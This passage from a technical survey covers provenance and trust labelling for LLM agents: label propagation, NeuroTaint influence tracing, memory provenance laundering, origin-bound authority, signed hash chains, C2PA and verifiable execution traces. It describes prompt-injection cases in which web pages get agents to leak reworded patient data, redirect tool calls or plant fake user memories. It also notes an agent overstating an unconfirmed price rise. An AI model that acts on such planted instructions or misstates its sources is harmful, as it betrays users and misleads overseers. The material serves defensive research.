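Labels don't correct a model's own mistakes either. In the sales office, the first agent changed "will probably go up" to "goes up" with no attacker involved. An "untrusted" label would still apply to the sentence, but it wouldn't show that the supplier had expressed doubt.

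### When little remains trusted

Labels become more restrictive as an agent combines more data, because the join never raises trust or widens a reader list. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. If the agent adds a third document that only Carla and Dev may read, only Carla may read the summary, even if it barely uses the third document.

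Compaction makes the problem worse. If the agent has read even one web page, a harness that compresses the whole history into a single summary has to label that summary untrusted. The employee's own rule, "Ask me before anything goes out", is then labelled untrusted as well. Constraint pinning keeps the rule as a separate item, which preserves its label.

Variables delay the spread of labels, but some tasks require the main model to read the data. An agent can't complete "the tasks due today in my to-do app" without knowing what they are. FIDES lets the model open a variable, and the conversation then takes on the variable's label.

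Costa and colleagues also describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that estimates which inputs influenced a response, then regenerates the response from those inputs alone. The new response can carry a less restrictive label. *PACE* reports that RTBAS, another labelling system, asks the user when its automatic checks can't establish that an action is safe.

### Tracing influence through rewritten text

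Labels would spread less if software could identify which inputs had influenced an output. Taint tracking, the standard way to follow untrusted data through a program, does this by tracing values as they move between variables and memory addresses. But a language model reads everything in its context and writes new text instead of copying values, and that text may share no phrase with its source.

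Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe three ways for outside data to influence an action without leaving an obvious trail:

- *Rewriting.* A web page tells a research agent to include a confidential patient note but reword it. The final memo reveals the diagnosis without repeating any of the original text.
- *Influence on decisions.* A search result claims that all findings must first go to a certain web address. The agent calls a different tool as a result, although none of the search result's text need appear in what it sends.
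- *Memory.* An agent stores a revenue forecast on one day and uses it in a report three days later, by which time labels kept only for the first session have disappeared.

Their tool, NeuroTaint, uses the log to reconstruct how outside sources influenced the agent after it has finished. It builds a graph of what the agent read, stored and did, and saves the graph between sessions. For each sensitive tool call, it looks for traces of every outside source that could have reached the call. It first checks for a unique code that it added to the source text, then for shared strings, then for similar meaning. It also compares the call with short chunks of the source, since one hidden paragraph may have little effect on the overall meaning of a long page.

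If none of these checks finds a match, NeuroTaint replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a model whether the agent would still have made the call. NeuroTaint counts a "no" as evidence that the source influenced the call, although the answer is a prediction rather than an observation of what the agent does.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Outside data influenced a sensitive call in half of them:

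| Tool | Influence detected (of 200) | False alarms (of 200) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| FIDES | 108 | 106 | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 |

The comparison is less one-sided than it looks. FIDES is designed to prevent risky actions, not to establish what caused them, so it treats any path from an outside source to a sensitive call as a risk. It flagged none of the 80 scenarios in four frameworks, so it may not have been working properly there. Without those four, its recall would be about 68%, but its precision would still be 50.5%. On the InjecAgent benchmark, where the only question is whether an action was unsafe, the two tools performed almost equally.

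NeuroTaint's reported false-alarm rate of 8% may also be too low. Cai and colleagues used a similarity threshold of 0.60 for ordinary comparisons but a stricter 0.95 for "safe-control" policies. If these policies applied to the benchmark's harmless scenarios, the stricter threshold would have prevented some false alarms. An operator couldn't apply it the same way without knowing in advance which cases were harmless. Even at 8%, most alarms in ordinary traffic would be false. If outside data had influenced 10 of 1,000 records, NeuroTaint would flag about 9 of those 10 and about 79 of the other 990.

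Most of NeuroTaint's misses involved text that an agent had paraphrased repeatedly or retrieved from memory. NeuroTaint is better suited to investigation than prevention because it reads the log after the agent has acted.

### Sources lost in memory

Many agents save short notes for later sessions, and a model usually writes them. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, give the example of a web page that tells an agent to resume workflow PM-A011 when it sets up a monitor. The agent saves this as "user workflow memory", so in a later session the web page's instruction looks like one of the user's own habits.

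The researchers tried to fix this in several ways. One was a filter that read the finished notes and looked for signs of an outside source. Another asked the model to mention the source in each note. Their own system, PPMF, stores the source in fields that only the platform can write. Before each action, software finds the memories that support it and applies the trust level of the least trusted one. The table shows how often attacks succeeded:

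| Test and model that wrote the notes | No defence | Filter after summarising | Source mentioned in the note | PPMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented cases, Qwen2.5-3B | 87% | 87% | 97% | 0% |
| Invented cases, Llama3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Cases from AgentDojo, Qwen2.5-3B | 8% | 8% | 22% | 0% |

The filter had no effect because the source had already disappeared from the notes. Mentioning the source didn't help either, since nothing required the agent to act on the mention. The low attack rate in the last row is also misleading, because in 99% of those cases the note still presented outside content as the user's history or wishes, and a later task could use it.

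PPMF stopped every attack, which follows almost directly from its rule that risky actions require a recorded confirmation from the user. The attacks had no such confirmation. The more useful result is that all the confirmed, legitimate actions in these tests still worked. Checking actions without reliable source records also stopped every attack, but it blocked legitimate actions too.

In another test, the researchers deleted 20% of the source records. No attack succeeded, but only 81% of legitimate actions went through. False records were more dangerous than missing ones. Attacks succeeded about 9% of the time when 10% of confirmations were forged, and 11% when 10% of the risk labels were too low.

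A source record also has to identify the right source. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) tested a small coding assistant with the false claim that a project had moved to MongoDB. When the claim came directly from the web and carried a low trust level, the assistant never accepted it. When a trusted tool repeated the claim and the memory inherited the tool's trust level, the attack succeeded every time. Tracing the claim back to the web reduced the success rate to 0%. Singh describes this tracing but didn't build a general system for it, so the last result shows that correct labels help but doesn't show that software can always produce them.

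### Origin-bound authority

An agent may need to store information that it should never act on. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, separate permission to store information from "activation authority", which is permission for it to influence a later decision. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, makes that authority depend on where the information first came from.

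In this design, software sets the origin label from the channel through which data arrives, such as the user's prompt or a web search, and never from the text itself. The rules cover three ways to disguise a source. A note or summary that the agent makes from untrusted data stays untrusted. Passing untrusted data through a trusted tool doesn't make the output trusted. If someone plants ten copies of a claim to make it look as if several sources agree, the claim gets no more authority than it would from one copy.

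Louck used a model checker, a program that explores every possible state of a simplified system. It found an attack against any rule that relied on a memory's content or on a record of its derivation that summarising could break. It found none against origin-bound authority in any of the 3,270 reachable states. The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Every origin label is correct when the software writes it, so an attacker hasn't taken over a trusted channel.
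- Sources that count as independent really are independent.
- The attacker can't imitate the user's approval.
- The simplified system has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement for two confirming sources. A further machine check supports larger systems, but extending it to any size relies partly on an argument by hand.

In practice, software also has to know which stored item supplied the account number or address in a tool call, and the proof does not solve that problem. If the agent assembles an address from several memories, the link may be hard to recover, as with the rewritten text that NeuroTaint tries to trace. Louck leaves a complete solution to future work.

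In tests on eight models, disguised attacks succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and never with origin-bound authority (0 of 192 attempts for each of the three disguises). A rule modelled on CaMeL and FIDES did no better than no defence, but Louck had configured it to treat all stored memory as clean. The result therefore shows the danger of dropping labels between sessions, not a failure of CaMeL or FIDES.

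### Origin is not truth

A correct trust label can mislead a reader who takes it as a judgement of accuracy. For example, a trusted employee may misremember a price that an outside supplier's email states correctly. Tracing an action to its source doesn't show that the source is accurate either. Wang and colleagues note in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that a false memory can cause an action without giving any evidence for it.

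Singh measured what happens when good information arrives through a poor channel. The memory system keeps a probability for each possible value of a fact and updates it with every report. If there are two possible values, a report with trust level r multiplies the odds of the value it supports by

r / (1 − r)

At a trust level of 0.2, the factor is 1/4, so each false report makes the agent less likely to believe it. This is why 50 planted reports couldn't outweigh four trusted ones. At 0.5 a report has no effect, and above 0.5 enough repeated reports can outweigh the trusted ones. This matches Singh's simulations, where the defence held up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55.

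The same arithmetic can make the system reject correct updates. When correct updates arrived with a trust level of 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%, and to 21% in the worst group of cases. At that level the factor is 3/7, which is below 1, so the system treated a correction as evidence for the old value.

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) found a similar problem in a memory system that searches old conversations. The attack used plain false statements, such as a claim that the user had 15 Spotify playlists when they had 20. These made up 1.2% of the stored memories but cut the accuracy of answers from 85% to 30%. A content filter that caught 83% of hidden instructions in another test rejected none of the 360 false statements, because nothing in their wording marked them as false.

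The system ranks memories by adding a score for similarity to the question and a score for trust. A trusted memory stays ahead of an untrusted one only if the untrusted one's advantage in similarity is smaller than

0.7 × trust weight / similarity weight

where 0.7 is the difference in trust between the two channels. With the default weights of 0.15 and 0.60, the limit was 0.175. The false statements closely imitated the questions and had an advantage of 0.32, so the defence did almost nothing. With weights of 0.35 and 0.45, the limit rose to 0.544 and accuracy recovered to 48%.

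However, similarity can't exceed 1, so with the new weights, any trusted memory with a similarity above about 0.46 outranked every untrusted one. When Karunanidhi labelled the true answers as untrusted and planted no false ones, accuracy fell from 86% to 4%. Most of the failures were at least visible, because the agent usually replied that it didn't know. Karunanidhi suggests limiting untrusted memories' share of the search results instead of lowering their scores, but hasn't tested this.

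### Raising trust through approval

An agent that could never act on outside information would be of little use, so systems that use trust labels need a safe way to raise the trust level of outside data. They can't base this on the text itself. When Singh's system judged claims by their wording alone, it gave confidently worded false claims a reliability of 0.96.

Prudentia lets a user endorse a whole piece of data. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals. But any instruction hidden in the email becomes trusted too. Prudentia doesn't offer an equivalent for secrecy, because whether someone may share private data usually depends on the recipient and purpose.

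Louck's design ties approval to a single action. The approval specifies the tool, the exact value (such as the account to pay) and the amount, and works only once. If the agent changes the account after the user has agreed, the approval no longer matches and the software refuses the payment.

Two independent trusted sources, such as a company's supplier register and its bank, can also confirm a value without involving the user. Two copies of the same web page wouldn't count. In Louck's tests, no attack succeeded with one compromised source, but 67% succeeded with two independent compromised sources. Requiring three sources stopped those attacks but meant asking the user more often. Removing this route reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 96% to 77%.

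In the sales office, the harness could show the employee the finished notice, its recipients and the labels of the email it was based on. If the employee approved, the second agent could send only that text to only those customers. Changing 12% to 15% would require a new approval. The price increase would still be unconfirmed until the supplier, or another source with reliable knowledge of it, confirmed it.

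## Signed records and metadata that survive copying

Anyone who can edit the harness's database can change a trust label from "untrusted" to "trusted", and outside auditors and customers usually can't see the database at all. Cryptographic signatures let them check whether a record has changed since it was signed.

### Hashes, signatures and chained logs

SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash function, turns any sequence of bytes into a 32-byte hash. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one byte gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. If a monitor keeps the hash of the supplier's email, it can later check whether a stored copy is identical to the original. The hash doesn't show who wrote the email, and the check won't detect tampering by someone who can replace both the email and the hash.

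A digital signature links a record to its signer. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Software computes the signature from the record and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone who had the private key signed exactly these bytes.

Separate signatures on log entries don't reveal that someone has deleted an entry. In a hash-chained log, each hash also covers the one before it:

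hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two sequences of bytes. If someone changes or deletes entry 3 of 100, the later hashes no longer match. An attacker who controls the whole log could recompute them all, or cut off the last ten entries, so the harness has to send the newest hash regularly to someone the attacker doesn't control. If it does this once an hour, an attacker can still rewrite up to an hour of records.

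| Mechanism | What a successful check establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The bytes match those hashed earlier | Someone may have replaced the hash too |
| Signature | The holder of a key signed these bytes | The record may be false or incomplete |
| Hash chain, with the newest hash held elsewhere | Nobody has changed, removed or reordered the entries up to that hash | The software may never have logged an event |

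None of these would have exposed the gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log, because Microsoft's software would have signed the incomplete entry.

### When one byte changes

Suppose a harness signs `{"price_rise":12}` and a logging tool later stores it as `{"price_rise": 12}`. The extra space doesn't affect the data, but the hash changes and the signature check fails. Reordering the fields or encoding an é differently has the same effect. A monitor that sees only the failed check can't tell harmless reformatting from tampering, and if formatting causes failures every day, operators will probably start to ignore them.

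One remedy is a canonical form, an agreed way of writing the data. Before signing a record and again before checking the signature, software puts the fields in a fixed order, removes optional spaces and writes numbers in one format. Both versions of the price record then produce the same bytes. A canonical form only helps with differences everyone has agreed to ignore, so it can't keep a signature valid after an agent has summarised the text.

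The alternative is for the software that makes each new version to sign a record containing the hashes of its input and output. Software developers already use this method to trace a program back to its source code. The download page for Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* includes such a record, which lists the file's hash, the exact version of the source code, the automated workflow that built the file and an entry in a public log. A user can check where the file came from, but the record doesn't show that the code is safe.

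### A signed chain from email to report

Suppose the sales manager wants a weekly report on prices. The mail gateway receives the supplier's email, the first agent summarises it, and the second agent writes the report from the summary. The software at each step signs a record, shown here with invented, shortened hashes:

```json
[
  {"signer": "mail-gateway", "action": "receive",
   "inputs": [], "output": "3f9a", "signature": "..."},
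  {"signer": "harness-1", "action": "summarise",
   "inputs": ["3f9a"], "output": "b210", "signature": "..."},
  {"signer": "harness-2", "action": "write_report",
   "inputs": ["b210"], "output": "77ce", "signature": "..."}
]
```

A monitor can work backwards from the report:

1. It hashes the report, gets 77ce, and finds the record with that output.
2. It checks the signature on that record and follows the input hash, b210, to the stored summary.
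3. It hashes the summary to confirm that this is the version the second agent used.
4. It repeats the process to reach the email, where it can read "not confirmed".

If someone had edited the stored summary, its hash would no longer be b210. If they had also edited the record to match, the signature check would fail. But every check passes when the first agent reports a probable price rise as definite, because its harness signs whatever summary the agent writes. The monitor gets authentic copies of both texts from the chain, but a person or model still has to compare them to notice that the uncertainty was lost.

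The chain can also be incomplete. If the first agent had read a second email that its harness didn't list as an input, all the signatures would still be valid. A harness can avoid this by listing everything in the agent's context, but then the record doesn't show which of those inputs the agent used. The company also has to keep the originals, because nobody can reconstruct an email from its hash.

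### Content Credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching signed records to images, video, documents and other files. In version 2.3 of the specification, C2PA (2026) calls the signed unit a manifest, or Content Credential. A manifest has three parts:

- *Assertions* are statements about the file, such as which program edited it.
- The *claim* lists the hash of each assertion, in a canonical encoding.
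- The *claim signature* covers the claim, so a change to any assertion shows up as a mismatch.

A new manifest can list earlier files as "ingredients" and keep their manifests, creating a chain like the one from email to report. The standard also separates assertions the signer makes from those that software gathered, and attributes only the first kind to the signer. A harness could therefore record a tool call it ran as its own assertion, and an agent's remark that "sales approved this" as gathered.

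C2PA's principles exclude judgements about whether provenance is "good" or "bad". A validator checks only that the assertions belong to the file, have the right form and are free from tampering.

A *hard binding* connects the manifest to the file through a hash. The manifest usually sits inside the file, so the hash skips the bytes that contain it. The software that creates the manifest has to choose the skipped range so that an attacker can't change how the file is interpreted by altering those bytes. Resizing or recompressing an image breaks the hard binding even if nobody has tampered with the picture.

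A *soft binding* is meant to survive such changes. It is either a fingerprint computed from the visible or audible content, or an invisible watermark. If a platform strips the manifest, software can use the soft binding to search a repository for a stored copy. The recovered manifest describes the original file, but it doesn't show that the copy is unaltered, because a soft binding tolerates changes. C2PA therefore forbids using one as a hard binding. A text watermark would have to survive paraphrase, and most don't.

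Metadata can also fail to reach the people it was meant for. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a fake video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told users that it wasn't real. A platform could keep the metadata without displaying it, so the test is better evidence of whether platforms label fake videos than of whether they preserve the metadata.

### Invisible metadata in plain text

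Unlike an image file, a sentence copied from a chat window has no room for a manifest. Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard added a method for plain text that uses Unicode's 256 variation selectors, invisible characters that normally select a particular form of the character before them. Each selector represents one of the 256 possible values of a byte, so software can write the whole manifest invisibly at the end of the text.

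This makes short texts much larger. In UTF-8, 240 of the selectors take four bytes each and the other 16 take three, so a 2,000-byte manifest would add nearly 8,000 bytes. The customer notice "From 1 March the K-40 costs 12% more." is only 37 bytes long.

The library *c2pa_unstructured_text* removes the invisible block and converts the remaining text to a standard Unicode form before hashing it, so either version of é passes the check. C2PA recommends the invisible method only where no other is feasible, according to the library's documentation. Encypher reports that version 2.4 also lets software put a manifest, or a link to one, in a source code comment or in the head of a web page. According to the library's documentation, the hash for source code and similar files covers the raw bytes, since these files should stay the same on disk.

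Unicode specialists Constable and Hadley (2026) argue in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* that C2PA's invisible method uses valid characters but breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors. Unicode's technical committee had already reviewed a proposal for two invisible characters that would mark AI text. It broadly agreed with reviewers that such information belongs in markup, because control characters can interfere with search and text display. Constable and Hadley acknowledge that C2PA's placement of the characters makes those problems unlikely.

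The invisible method also conflicts with security filters that remove hidden characters. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that deletes several kinds of hidden characters from everything an agent reads and converts the rest to NFKC. A filter that also deleted variation selectors would remove the manifest. Even if the manifest survived, the conversion to NFKC could break the hard binding. A harness that needs both protections should check the manifest and store the result in a typed field before cleaning the text.

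### Proving what an agent did

A signature is weak evidence if the signer has a reason to lie. A company that runs an agent for a customer controls the harness, so it could alter the agent's answers before signing them. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

VET stands for Verifiable Execution Traces. An "Agent Identity Document" lists the agent's model, its tools and the method for checking each one. For models that the agent reaches over the internet, Grigor and colleagues mainly use web proofs:

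1. The harness and an independent notary jointly run the encrypted connection to the model's server. Neither can complete the session alone.
2. Only the harness can read the messages.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange, which works like a hash of text it hasn't seen.
4. The harness shows a verifier the relevant parts, but can hide its password for the service. The verifier checks them against the notary's signature and the identity document.

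A cheaper method sends the messages through a proxy inside a protected area of a processor. The proxy handles unencrypted messages, so the users have to trust the hardware to keep them secret. The table shows the average time per message in seconds:

| Model | Direct call | Protected proxy | Web proof, 1st message | Web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 7.3 |
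| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 8.9 |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 6.0 |

According to the abstract, the overhead of web proofs is typically below three times the direct call. That holds for first messages, but four of the five models exceeded that figure by the 32nd message. The comparison may overstate the later overhead, because the direct times come from a single short message, while the 32nd message includes the whole conversation. A full session of 32 messages with Claude Haiku 4.5 took 136 seconds, about 2.4 times as long as 32 short direct calls.

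The limit on session size is a bigger obstacle for agents. The researchers' notaries allowed 64 KB in each direction per session, or roughly 16,000 tokens of English, and many agents' prompts are longer. A larger limit takes longer to set up. Grigor and colleagues suggest summarising older turns to keep conversations short, but that would bring back the losses that compaction causes.

Proving that the model computed its output correctly takes far more computation. Such a proof took about 15 seconds for one output of a network with only 61,000 parameters. Web proofs avoid this computation because the verifier trusts the model's provider.

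In a demonstration, Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent that used the proxy for public market data and used web proofs for the model's decisions. Each decision took 5.8 seconds, compared with 4.2 when the model's messages also went through the proxy. The extra 1.6 seconds matters little for an occasional trade, but it would add up for an agent that makes hundreds of calls per task.

A company can still mislead a verifier without forging a proof. It can withhold an output, or run the agent several times and submit only the answer it prefers. It can also reuse an old proof, because VET doesn't prove that an output is recent. In the sales office, a proof could show that the model requested `send_email`, but not that the employee had approved the email.

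SafeHarness protects information inside a single harness. It uses an HMAC, a hash that requires a secret key, to detect changes to the agent's tools before a call. The same key creates and checks the HMAC, so anyone who can check it can also forge it. An HMAC is enough for a harness checking its own tools, but an outside auditor would need a signature.

Lin and colleagues also attach a source and a trust level to everything the agent reads. Messages from other agents start at medium trust and tool results at low trust. The first agent's brief would therefore receive medium trust even though it came from a low-trust email, unless a filter flagged it. Protecting the label from tampering would not correct this mistake. On average across the tests, SafeHarness reduced unsafe behaviour by about 38% and successful attacks by about 42%, but these figures cover all its defences together.

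After detecting an attack, SafeHarness can restore the agent, including its memory, to an earlier checkpoint. This removes planted text, but investigators may need that text to find out what happened. A harness should copy the entries it will discard to an append-only, hash-chained log before it restores the checkpoint.

### EU rules on marking AI content

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output, including text, in a machine-readable form that identifies it as artificially generated or manipulated. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) adds that deepfakes and AI-written text published on matters of public interest need a clear label, and that users must know when they are interacting with a chatbot. The Commission says these duties apply from 2 August 2026,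 but BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* reported a start on 2 December. A transition period for systems already on the market could explain the difference.

The code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026, is voluntary. Independent experts wrote it to help companies comply with Article 50, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that signatories generally have to combine several kinds of marking, because no single technique is enough. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, lists three:

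- Signed and time-stamped metadata that records whether AI generated or manipulated the content
- An imperceptible watermark
- Fingerprinting or logging, which is optional

IPTC considers C2PA the only technology that meets the criteria for signed metadata, although the code doesn't name it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* that Anthropic has signed the code.

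These rules are hard to apply to plain text. Constable and Hadley suggest that Unicode specialists would read the duty as covering structured formats such as PDF and HTML, while regulators might expect a mark even in a .txt file. In January 2026, Constable and Hadley expected Microsoft to argue that plain text should be exempt from enforcement.

A mark of this kind adds little for an agent monitor. In the sales office, a model wrote every text that came after the supplier's email, so marking each one as AI-generated would give the monitor no new information.

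### Where to put the checks

Saltzer, Reed and Clark argued in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984) that some functions can be implemented fully and correctly only with information available to the applications at the two ends of a system. Their main example is copying a file between computers. The network can check every packet on every link, but an error may still occur when a computer reads the file from disk or moves it between buffers. The receiving application therefore has to compare a checksum of the finished file with the original's. Checking packets can still save time, because resending one bad packet is faster than resending the whole file.

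"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network at MIT that checked packets on each link but not inside the gateways. One gateway occasionally swapped two bytes while copying data. The swaps corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and the files' owners had to compare them by hand with old printouts.

A summariser that drops "not confirmed" resembles the faulty gateway, because the records before and after it can both have valid signatures despite the loss. In the sales office, the end-to-end check belongs immediately before `send_email` runs, where software can compare the notice with the employee's request and the supplier's email. Signatures help by showing that the request and the supplier's email are the originals.

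The check is harder than in file copying because the notice is supposed to differ from the email. A hash comparison can't determine whether the change is acceptable, so a rule or a model has to judge it. The check also has to happen before the action, because nobody can recall an email from 212 customers. Earlier checks are still worth running if they use few resources, since they can stop an error before other agents build on it and show which step introduced it.

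### Privacy, storage and keys

A hash can reveal private text that is easy to guess. Someone who knows that a notice has the form "the K-40 costs X% more" could hash 100 versions and see which one matches. C2PA lets software add 16 or 32 random bytes, called a salt, to an assertion before hashing it. If a company later deletes both the text and the salt, the hash remains in the chain, but no one can use it to test guesses.

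C2PA also allows software to redact assertions from an earlier manifest if the new claim lists them, so readers can see that something was removed. The law firm PLMJ notes that the EU code recommends keeping personal and commercial data out of any additional metadata. A signed approval could therefore contain a random number instead of the employee's name.

Hashes and signatures take up little space. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes and a signature in the common Ed25519 format is 64, so a million log entries need about 96 MB for both. Storing the original emails and transcripts takes more space. To create a C2PA manifest, software may also have to fetch credentials from an online service. C2PA recommends creating manifests as rarely as possible, at significant events such as creating or exporting a file. An agent's harness could follow a similar rule by hashing every log entry and signing the newest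 hash only at handoffs, approvals and consequential tool calls.

Key management is harder, because if the agent's harness holds the private key, an attacker who takes over the harness can sign false records. A separate signing service protects the key, but it will still sign a false record if the harness submits one. The service helps more if it receives some facts independently of the harness, such as approvals sent directly from the employee's screen.

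A stolen key also casts doubt on older signatures, because the thief can backdate new ones. A time stamp from an outside authority shows which records existed before the theft. C2PA uses trusted time stamps for this purpose, and they also let a validator accept a signature after the signer's certificate has expired. VET depends on its notary's key in the same way. Grigor and colleagues suggest splitting the notary's role among several parties so that one stolen key isn't enough to forge a proof.
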